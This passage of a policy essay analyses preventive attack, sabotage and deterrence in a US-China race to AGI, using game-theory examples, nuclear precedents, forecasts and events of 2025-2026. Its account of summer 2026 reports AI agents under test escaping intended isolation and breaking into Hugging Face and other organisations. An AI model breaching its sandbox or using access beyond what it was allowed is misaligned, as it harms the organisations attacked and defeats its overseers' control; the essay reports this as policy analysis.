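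As in the simpler bargaining model, this works only for benefits that a war would destroy. If AI makes the disputed prize itself five times larger and each side still loses 2 in a war, attacking is worthwhile when the shift is up to almost eight years away. If those losses also grow fivefold, the limit stays at three years.

The size of the shift in power matters too. If the declining state expected to lose all chance of winning a later war (a Δ of 0.5), it would attack up to almost eight years before its rival reached AGI, given the original prize and costs. If it expected its chance to fall by only 0.2, it would never attack, because the loss of 4 would be no larger than the combined costs of war. Much of the danger of an early attack therefore comes from the belief that AGI brings total dominance.

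### Attacking now or waiting

The condition assumes that the declining state must attack now or never. If it could attack in any year before the shift, it would usually do better to wait. With three years to go and costs of 2, receiving all the income for two years and attacking in the third is worth 9.2, compared with 8 for attacking at once. Even with only half the income for those two years, waiting would be worth 8.2. If the shift were ten years away, the state would attack in the last year before it, so a distant arrival would delay the attack rather than prevent it.

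But a state can wait only if it knows roughly when the shift will come. Suppose it doesn't know the date and receives half the income each year. Waiting a year gains it 0.1 by putting off the war, but it loses 1.9 if the shift happens first. It should attack now if the chance of a shift within the year is above about 5 per cent, meaning an expected wait of less than about 19 years. The rival could delay the attack by conceding more. If the rival gave up the whole income, the state would attack only if the yearly chance were above about 32 per cent, meaning an expected wait of less than about three years.

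A steady decline also removes the advantage of waiting. If the state's chance of winning falls by 0.1 a year for three years, the best peace is again worth just under 8, but waiting a year to attack is worth only 6.7. The state must therefore either attack at once or accept its decline. If the same total decline takes ten years, the best peace is worth about 11.5, and the state never has a reason to attack.

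A long conversion lag could slow the shift in this way, because factories and armed forces would take many years to absorb AGI. If rivals expected the whole effect to arrive overnight on a known date, the danger would be greatest just before that date. Governments would probably face both gradual change and a lasting fear of a sudden jump.

### Four variables and a low probability

Political judgements about a preventive attack involve more than the timing and size of the shift. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework for making these judgements. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarises its four variables in his newsletter, quoting the RAND version (*Import AI 430*, 2025).

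Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect these to arrive quickly and the first state's advantage to last. Expected growth can therefore make an attack more likely if leaders think their rival will get most of it. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as Clark notes, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

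Whether a state would attack also depends on how likely the attack is to work and how long it would delay the rival. In the model above, a war settles the dispute for good, but an attack on data centres might only delay the rival. Suppose a state receives 0.5 a year now and will receive 0.2 a year once power shifts in a year's time. Stopping the shift for ever is worth 5.7, delaying it by ten years is worth 2.3, and delaying it by two years is worth only 0.6. If the attack itself reduced the state's payoff by 2, it would be worth making for a certain ten-year delay but not for a two-year one. If it had only an even chance of working, success would have to delay the rival by at least 24 years.

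The third variable is how much the attacker would lose, including through retaliation, lost trade and the danger of a general war. Some attacks, such as covert sabotage, fall short of war. In the same example, sabotage that lost the attacker 0.1 would be worthwhile even if it delayed the rival by only a year, since that delay is worth almost 0.3. Deniable operations with small losses could therefore be attractive to a government that would never consider missile strikes.

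Finally, leaders have to judge whether conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as open war or as coercion once the rival is stronger. The model assumes that the rising state will use all its new strength. If the declining state saw only an even chance of that, its expected loss in the first example would halve to 3. That is less than the 4 the two sides would lose in a war, so it would not attack. A rival that could credibly show limited aims would remove the motive to attack without slowing its AI development.

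Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting AGI first. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of their paper, reaches the same conclusion about "preventive attacks", a broader term that also covers strikes short of war.

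A state with a monopoly on AGI would know what its AGI could do and might have better tools for an attack. A state that was behind would have to guess how close its rival was and might attack too late. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, although some officials in Washington discussed doing so before the Soviets had a bomb. President Truman rejected preventive war. The United States still had few bombs, and Soviet forces could have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

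RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of nuclear proliferation, suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do may make the pressure to attack especially strong. That uncertainty may also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. In the model, too, waiting is dangerous because a sudden shift is possible, but an attack is less worthwhile when a state is unsure how much its rival will gain.

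*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND exercise based their advice to the American government partly on how much time they thought it had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. An aggressive response isn't necessarily a military one, and players in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences of their advice. Still, a belief in short timelines seems to affect how carefully a government decides as well as what it chooses.

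### Past attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have repeatedly considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon. The table gives some of the main cases.

| Date | Programme | What the threatened state did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | China | The United States studied an attack and sounded out the Soviet Union, but did not attack | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
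| 1981 | Iraq | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a secret programme, which ended after the 1991 Gulf War |
| 1994 | North Korea | The United States planned a strike on the Yongbyon complex, then negotiated a freeze | The freeze collapsed in 2002–03, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| 2007 | Syria | Israel destroyed a reactor in the desert | Syria did not retaliate or rebuild it |
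| 2009–10 | Iran | Sabotage widely attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them and expanded its programme |
| June 2025 | Iran | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium |

None of the countries in the table had nuclear weapons when another state attacked it or considered doing so. The United States and China both have them, which makes open war between them far more dangerous than Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. The closest precedent for an attack on a nuclear-armed great power is probably the Soviet Union's threat to China in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. During a border conflict, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities, but the Soviet Union did not carry one out.

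The damage expected from a war was decisive in Korea. In 1994 American commanders estimated that a war would cause about half a million South Korean military casualties in its first three months. North Korea could cause much of this damage with artillery within range of Seoul, so it could deter an attack without a nuclear weapon. *Offense, defense, and preventive attack after World War II*, a dissertation, examines why the United States attacked Iraq but only considered attacking North Korea, when both were minor powers. The threat to Seoul explains much of the difference.

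Israel wanted to destroy Iraq's Osirak reactor before it contained radioactive fuel, because an attack after that could have spread fallout over Baghdad. This deadline, which came well before Iraq could have built a bomb, influenced the raid. An AI project could create a similar deadline if it were about to move from one vulnerable site to many protected ones.

Most of the attacks delayed the programmes they targeted, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the Osirak raid also led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret weapons programme. AI may be harder to set back than a nuclear programme because a company can keep copies of a model in several places and rent computing power elsewhere, whereas a reactor is a single large target. If a government could replace lost chips as quickly as xAI installed its own in Memphis, an attacker would have to strike repeatedly. A shortage of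 chips or power equipment would lengthen the delay.

Hostility between the two states also matters. A 2010 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, when they had fought that country before, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two had conflicting foreign policy interests. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but the two countries have not fought a war with each other since.

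Older power shifts suggest that military plans also matter. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee examines twelve shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945. He argues that a declining state is likely to start a war if its strategy relies on rapid manoeuvre, because it expects a quick victory, and likely to let the shift pass if it expects a long war of attrition. This fits most of the twelve cases, but the sample is small and predates nuclear weapons. If it also applies to AI, leaders who thought a cyberattack could quickly disable a rival's programme would be more likely to attack than leaders who expected a long struggle.

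### Why both sides might sabotage

Unlike war, sabotage could continue for years while both states were officially at peace. Root models the United States and China as two players who can cooperate or sabotage each other on the path to AGI. Cooperation gives both the most economic growth, but in the single-round game each sabotages the other whatever it expects its rival to do.

Here is an invented example of how this can happen. Suppose each state gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 7 and its victim gets 1. Each state then does better by sabotaging, whether its rival cooperates (7 instead of 6) or sabotages (2 instead of 1). This is another prisoner's dilemma, and mutual sabotage leaves each state with 4 less than mutual cooperation would. It might also delay the medical and economic benefits of AI for everyone else.

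Root then adds two features to the game: breakthroughs that might lead to "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Both increase the incentive to compete. He finds that repeating the game also makes matters worse. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repetition could support restraint, because each state could punish the other for racing. Punishment would be less effective if sabotage left the victim too weak to respond, or if the victim couldn't tell who was responsible.

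The incentive can reverse when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse. In the invented example, suppose each state's sabotage adds 1.5 to both states' expected losses. Each state then does better by cooperating, whatever its rival does. If the rival cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 and sabotaging is worth 5.5. If the rival sabotages, cooperating is worth −0.5 and sabotaging is worth −1.

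That result depends on how the losses add up. If one state's sabotage causes the whole loss of 1.5 and the second state's adds nothing, a state whose rival sabotages it gets 0.5 by doing the same and −0.5 by holding back. Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are then both stable, and the states again have to trust each other. A longer wait for AGI would give the dangers more time to build up, but governments would respond only if they noticed the dangers and believed that sabotage made them worse.

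### Peace through threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring states from aggressive bids to dominate through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that made such a bid would face preventive sabotage by its rivals, which could range from covertly degrading a training run to physically destroying data centres.

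MAIM belongs to a broader plan that also includes keeping advanced chips from dangerous actors and staying competitive. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act against a state's bid for superintelligence because either outcome would threaten them. If the leading state kept control of superintelligence, it could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same case and adds that Russia would have a reason to sabotage the leader despite having little chance of building superintelligence first. The leader might therefore have to deter several states at once.

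The threat could work in the RAND model if the damage were large and likely enough. In the earlier example, where AGI was worth 100 to the first state and 20 to the second, a state gained 6 by racing alone when the shared loss was 10. Now suppose its rival has an even chance of disabling the project, which would remove that gain and destroy equipment. Racing is unattractive if the equipment is worth more than 6. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the equipment would have to be worth more than 24. Weak sabotage may therefore fail to deter a rival and still provoke it.

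Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticise the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They add that neither could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. A state might also try to finish before its rival attacked, and a finished superintelligence could prevent the attack.

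Their most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers can retaliate after a first strike, so neither side has to shoot first. Under MAIM, states have to act before the danger arrives. They would watch each other's laboratories with growing suspicion, and a false alarm could start a conflict neither side wanted.

The critics' point about credibility applies better to bombing than to cyberattacks, which could focus on a few important training runs. If sabotage were impossible, states would also be less likely to start a war by mistake. But leaders could overestimate their ability to carry out sabotage, or respond to limited sabotage with something much larger. It may therefore be hard to make the threat strong enough to deter a rival without making a crisis more dangerous.

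It is also unclear what would trigger sabotage. The TIME article suggests that rivals would act as a state approached superintelligence that could repeatedly improve itself, but outsiders would find it hard to tell how close the state was. If AI did 10 per cent of a company's research one year and 40 per cent the next, nobody could say exactly when the bid for dominance had begun. The two governments could agree on limits in advance, but they would need inspectors to check compliance.

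### Making an attack less useful

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand an attack by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy's model is the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

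Resilience affects both sides of the condition for attacking. If data centres are dispersed, protected and able to replace one another, an attack costs more and achieves less. If a state can withstand its rival's new weapons, it loses less if the rival gets AGI first. In the first example, a war that cost each side 2 was worthwhile when the shift was a year away. If better defences meant that the declining state's chance of winning would fall by 0.2 instead of 0.3, it would have no reason to attack.

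Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI abroad, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and prepare its society for AI-assisted cyberattacks and terrorism. He admits that the promises would not be enough on their own, because the two countries trust each other too little. A frightened government could abandon a promise not to attack, just as it could abandon a promise not to exploit greater strength.

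Mueller's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues groups the ways to avert an attack into three types. A state can protect itself so that an attack would fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or offer its rival something that makes peace more attractive, such as shared technology. A covert attack is difficult to punish because the victim may not know who did it, but protection works even against an unknown attacker.

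But protecting a project can also prompt an attack. If a rival knows that an attack will be harder once the leader has dispersed its data centres, it may see the time before then as its last chance to strike. The rival may also think that the leader is protecting its project so that it can seize an advantage safely. Defences that protect society in general, such as secure power grids and hospitals, are less alarming because they don't help anyone build AGI first.

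### How much warning each proposal needs

MAIM works best if AGI is near enough for governments to take it seriously but the last stage of development takes long enough for rivals to respond. Suppose a rival needs six months to discover a dangerous project, two months to decide how to respond, and one month to sabotage it. If the last stage takes three months, the sabotage comes six months too late. If it takes two years, the rival has time to act. If it takes ten years, there may be no obvious moment to act, and the rival would have to repeat the sabotage for years.

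Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and thinks many of its advantages will take years to become useful. If he is right, states have time to build resilience, and neither side faces a single moment when it must attack. He accepts that leaders who expected a sudden jump might still attack. His strategy is therefore safest when governments share his view of the technology, although he intends it to help even if they don't.

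Frelinger and Mueller intend Rideout to be useful whatever path AI takes, but it needs time to put in place. A government can improve some cyber defences within months, while new power lines and protected data centres can take years. If AGI arrived next year and quickly gave the leader usable power, Rideout could do little beyond repairing the most obvious weaknesses. If AGI arrived in ten years, or its military effects took that long to appear, much more of the protection could be in place.

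## What the United States and China expect and do

Governments can't know when AGI will arrive, so they act on what they believe. Published forecasts for broadly similar systems range from 2028 to beyond 2050. Neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping has publicly endorsed any of these dates, and both governments have taken steps that fit more than one forecast.

### The spread of forecasts

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead report that Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of an automated coder arriving by mid-2028, where his earlier forecast had been late 2029. They had come to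 think the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey sets a much higher standard for AGI, which has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, asks about two kinds of system. Its "weakly general" AI has to pass a few set tests, such as a school mathematics exam and a classic video game. Its "general" AI also has to assemble a model car.

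| Who made the forecast, and when | What has to arrive | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all non-physical work | 2047, if it arrives this century |
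| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it arrives this century |

The expert panel gave AGI only an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, so its answers imply a roughly 40 per cent chance by 2050. The institute has also warned that, judging by recent test results, its experts seem to be underestimating progress.

At the end of 2024, forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI by 2031. Their date has since moved more than a year later, while Kokotajlo's has moved earlier. Estimates in the large surveys of AI researchers changed the most. In 2022, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2060. A year later, they gave the same chance for 2047.

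The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. An AI could replace programmers in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer in 2040. But a government that has to choose one date could easily pick the wrong one. In the earlier RAND example, restraint required an expected wait of more than seven years. Kokotajlo's date implies a wait of under three years and the Metaculus date for general AI implies nearly nine, so two governments that relied on different forecasters could make opposite choices.

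### What each government says it expects

In November 2026 Trump called AI the greatest transformation since the Industrial Revolution, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That matches the definition of transformative AI, but he gave no date for what is still to come. He also says that "whoever wins SI wins", using SI for "super intelligence". The Trump administration now uses that term for artificial intelligence in general, as Frudd explains in *Bessent* (2026). Trump may therefore mean winning the market for today's products, so his words are poor evidence that he expects machines far more capable than people.

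Other American statements also conflict. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong. Both wanted the United States to stay ahead, but only the commission's advice depended on AGI being within reach.

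Chinese policy documents put more emphasis on using AI. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods and public services. Xi has also promoted open-source AI abroad. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, quoted by the Daily Jagran, he offered to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities.

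Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They point out that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that people connected with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and gain from policies aimed at beating China.

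However, Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was his company's ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder has long said that he wants to build AGI. A government could also start a secret programme without changing its public plans. And a country that spreads AI through its economy trains the engineers and builds many of the data centres that it would need for a race. Rendall and colleagues are probably right about China's current priorities, but China could still speed up quickly.

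They doubt that the United States is racing consistently either, because it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China. A government that expected AGI in two years and wanted to build it first would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips it needs to catch up. The chip sales make more sense if the administration thinks the contest will be long, or if it cares more about exports than about AGI.

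### How a mistaken belief can start a race

The United States began work on the atomic bomb largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about German research. The German army looked into a bomb but concluded in 1942 that it could not have one in time to affect the war. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project had made little progress. The physicist Joseph Rotblat soon left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

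The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, since two chemists in Berlin had discovered fission the previous December and the Allies knew little about German research. The race continued after that original reason had gone, which is what matters for AI. By then the project employed over 100,000 people, the bomb was nearly finished, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

The supposed "missile gap" had a similar effect. In 1958 American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Satellite photographs disproved this in 1961, but the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1967. The real gap favoured America, and it was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, which put both countries in danger.

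The same thing could happen with AI in a coordination game. In the earlier RAND example with a shared loss of 20, each state had to be more than 80 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before it would hold back itself. Suppose American analysts are 90 per cent confident that China is holding back. They then discover a huge new data centre, which they think is three times as likely if China is racing. Their confidence should fall to 75 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the United States starts to race. The analysts reasoned correctly, but China may have built the data centre to run chatbots and factory software. If China then races in response, that would seem to confirm the Americans' suspicion.

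Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks American perceptions of China are already distorted. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down and getting no clear answer. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet people keep describing China as about to catch up. She argues that they mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole country.

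If no lead ever feels large enough, a longer one won't produce restraint, whatever the models predict. But Qian's evidence comes from conversations and public debate, so it shows what people say about China more clearly than what officials would do with a lead of, say, three years.

Chinese commentators, in turn, distrust American motives. When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who said that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both aimed to contain China. Qi writes for the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, so the article is better evidence of what Beijing wanted people to read than of what its officials privately think. But the suspicion has some basis, because in the essay that began the debate, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also wanted to keep the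 democracies' lead as large as possible. A proposal to slow down can therefore make a rival less trusting if it comes with measures to hold that rival back.

#### What happens when people play the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Over several rounds, the players choose policies and research priorities, bargain with each other and sometimes act in secret. Facilitators decide the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years.

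Races repeatedly made the simulated world less stable, and good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Theft of AI systems and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

These observations are only weak evidence that states can end up in a race they would rather avoid. The designers chose the incentives, the facilitators judged the results, and there was no comparison group. Players also knew that the exercise was about very powerful AI. To test the effect of timelines, researchers would have to give some groups a short timeline and others a long one, and keep everything else the same.

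### Export controls when AGI is near or far

American controls on chip sales are the clearest example of a policy whose value depends on when transformative AI arrives. They reduce the computing power China has now, but they also encourage Chinese companies to buy from domestic chipmakers, which gives those chipmakers money and experience.

In the simple illustration below, China's computing power would grow by 30 per cent a year without controls. Controls immediately cut it to 30 per cent of what it would have been, but may also make it grow faster afterwards. The table shows China's computing power as a percentage of its level without controls.

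| China's yearly growth under controls | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (controls have no effect on growth) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 37% | 43% | 63% | 91% |
| 50% | 46% | 61% | 125% | 257% |

If AGI is three years away, the controls leave China with less than half the computing power it would have had without them, in every row of the table. If AGI is ten years away, the result depends on how much the controls speed up China's own industry. In the bottom row, China has more computing power after a little over eight years than it would have had without the controls. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about chips and still disagree about the controls because they expect AGI at different times.

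There is good evidence that the controls have held China back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Chinese chipmakers can't buy the most advanced manufacturing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

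China also appears to be replacing American chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made despite the restrictions. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. In Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025), Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai warned that American chipmakers could lose the Chinese market for good. The article also reports that Huang was unsure whether China would accept the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, even if Washington allowed its sale.

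Washington did allow the chips to be sold to China under licence, but Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because China wants to build its own industry. If he is right, the weak demand suggests that Beijing is willing to accept worse chips for a while in return for independence later, and doesn't prove that Chinese chips are good enough. Accepting worse chips is sensible only if Beijing expects the contest to last.

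How much of this the controls caused is disputed. China had been spending heavily on chips since at least 2014, years before the broad controls of October 2022, so it would have tried to become self-sufficient anyway. But private companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips until the controls restricted their access to better ones from Nvidia. The truth probably lies between the top and bottom rows of the table, but outcomes within that range still differ greatly after ten years.

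According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump said in November 2026 that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, in two or three years, when they are no longer the best. If AGI arrives in 2028, the race could be over before China gets the chips. If it arrives in 2050, the chips China could buy would always be two or three years behind, but it might buy enough of them to weaken its own chipmakers. Selling older chips is therefore a better policy if AGI is far off than if it is close.

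The controls can also support restraint. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. On this view, controls that extend a lead from seven months to twelve provide five more months for safety work. But the extra time helps only if the leader uses it for safety, and Qian found no agreement in Washington about when that would happen.

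China could also respond by restricting mineral exports. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent. Chipmakers and data centres depend on some of these minerals, so tight controls could slow both countries if China retaliated.

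### The record from July 2025 to December 2026

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It promised fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. It also included research on understanding and controlling AI systems, tests for national security risks, and better enforcement of chip controls. The title and most of the measures favour speed, but the plan gives safety some weight. Three days later, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026. The Standard reports that 37 countries had joined. Pax Silica, a rival American-led group that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supplies, had 26 signatories.

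Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and agreed to a trade truce, and in December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China. They met again in Beijing in May 2026. So relations were already improving before the summer, when AI became a more obvious danger.

#### The summer incidents and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and suspended some of its riskier training.

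On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him. Trump answered the next day. He compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said two days later that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

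China also rejected calls to slow down. Its foreign ministry replied that it saw no reason for a pause and that China would continue to develop AI openly for everyone's benefit, according to a Russian news report, *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The two governments rejected a slowdown within a few days of each other, and each could cite the other's refusal as a reason for its own.

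#### The September agreement

Less than two weeks later, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

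Neither text commits either country to slow down, share a model or accept an inspection. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump said the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

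#### November: new talks and new chip controls

Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. But he said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the exchange takes place, it could help with safety even in a race, because neither side would have to stop in order to use better tests.

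Six days later the Commerce Department closed a gap in the chip controls that had let Chinese companies use advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. HeadTopics reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

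Trump and Xi's meeting was friendly, but they left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that he would not allow "globalist regulation" of AI. But he told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on some joint guardrails, and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate" safety rules.

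Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than the agreement between Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the new agreement, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The two countries would also have to decide what counts as a major action and what counts as human control, since a commander who approves a list of targets in ten seconds may have little control over the decision.

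Both militaries are trying to use AI to act faster. Frudd reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do.

#### What followed

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group. As of early December, Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the *South China Morning Post*.

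*China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) describes a forum held in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought that evidence and markets should set the pace, rather than powerful people with interests of their own. But he also wanted to require companies to report accidents, and urged the US and Chinese governments to agree on what counts as an accident.

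The American companies had not changed their positions. In another essay, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. Altman wrote that OpenAI had already lost a competitive advantage by slowing down.

### Shorter timelines or greater danger?

The US and Chinese governments continued to compete over chips, data centres and military AI, while some companies showed restraint by slowing parts of their work. The two governments also agreed to talk, but that agreement doesn't require either to slow down.

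An incident channel is useful even to a state that intends to win the race. If Chinese AI agents escaped from a test and attacked an American power company, Washington might mistake the accident for an act of war. A telephone call could prevent that without delaying AGI. The agreement on military AI is also compatible with a race to build better AI models. Most of the game-theory models include only racing and holding back as options, so they leave out this kind of cooperation between states that are still racing.

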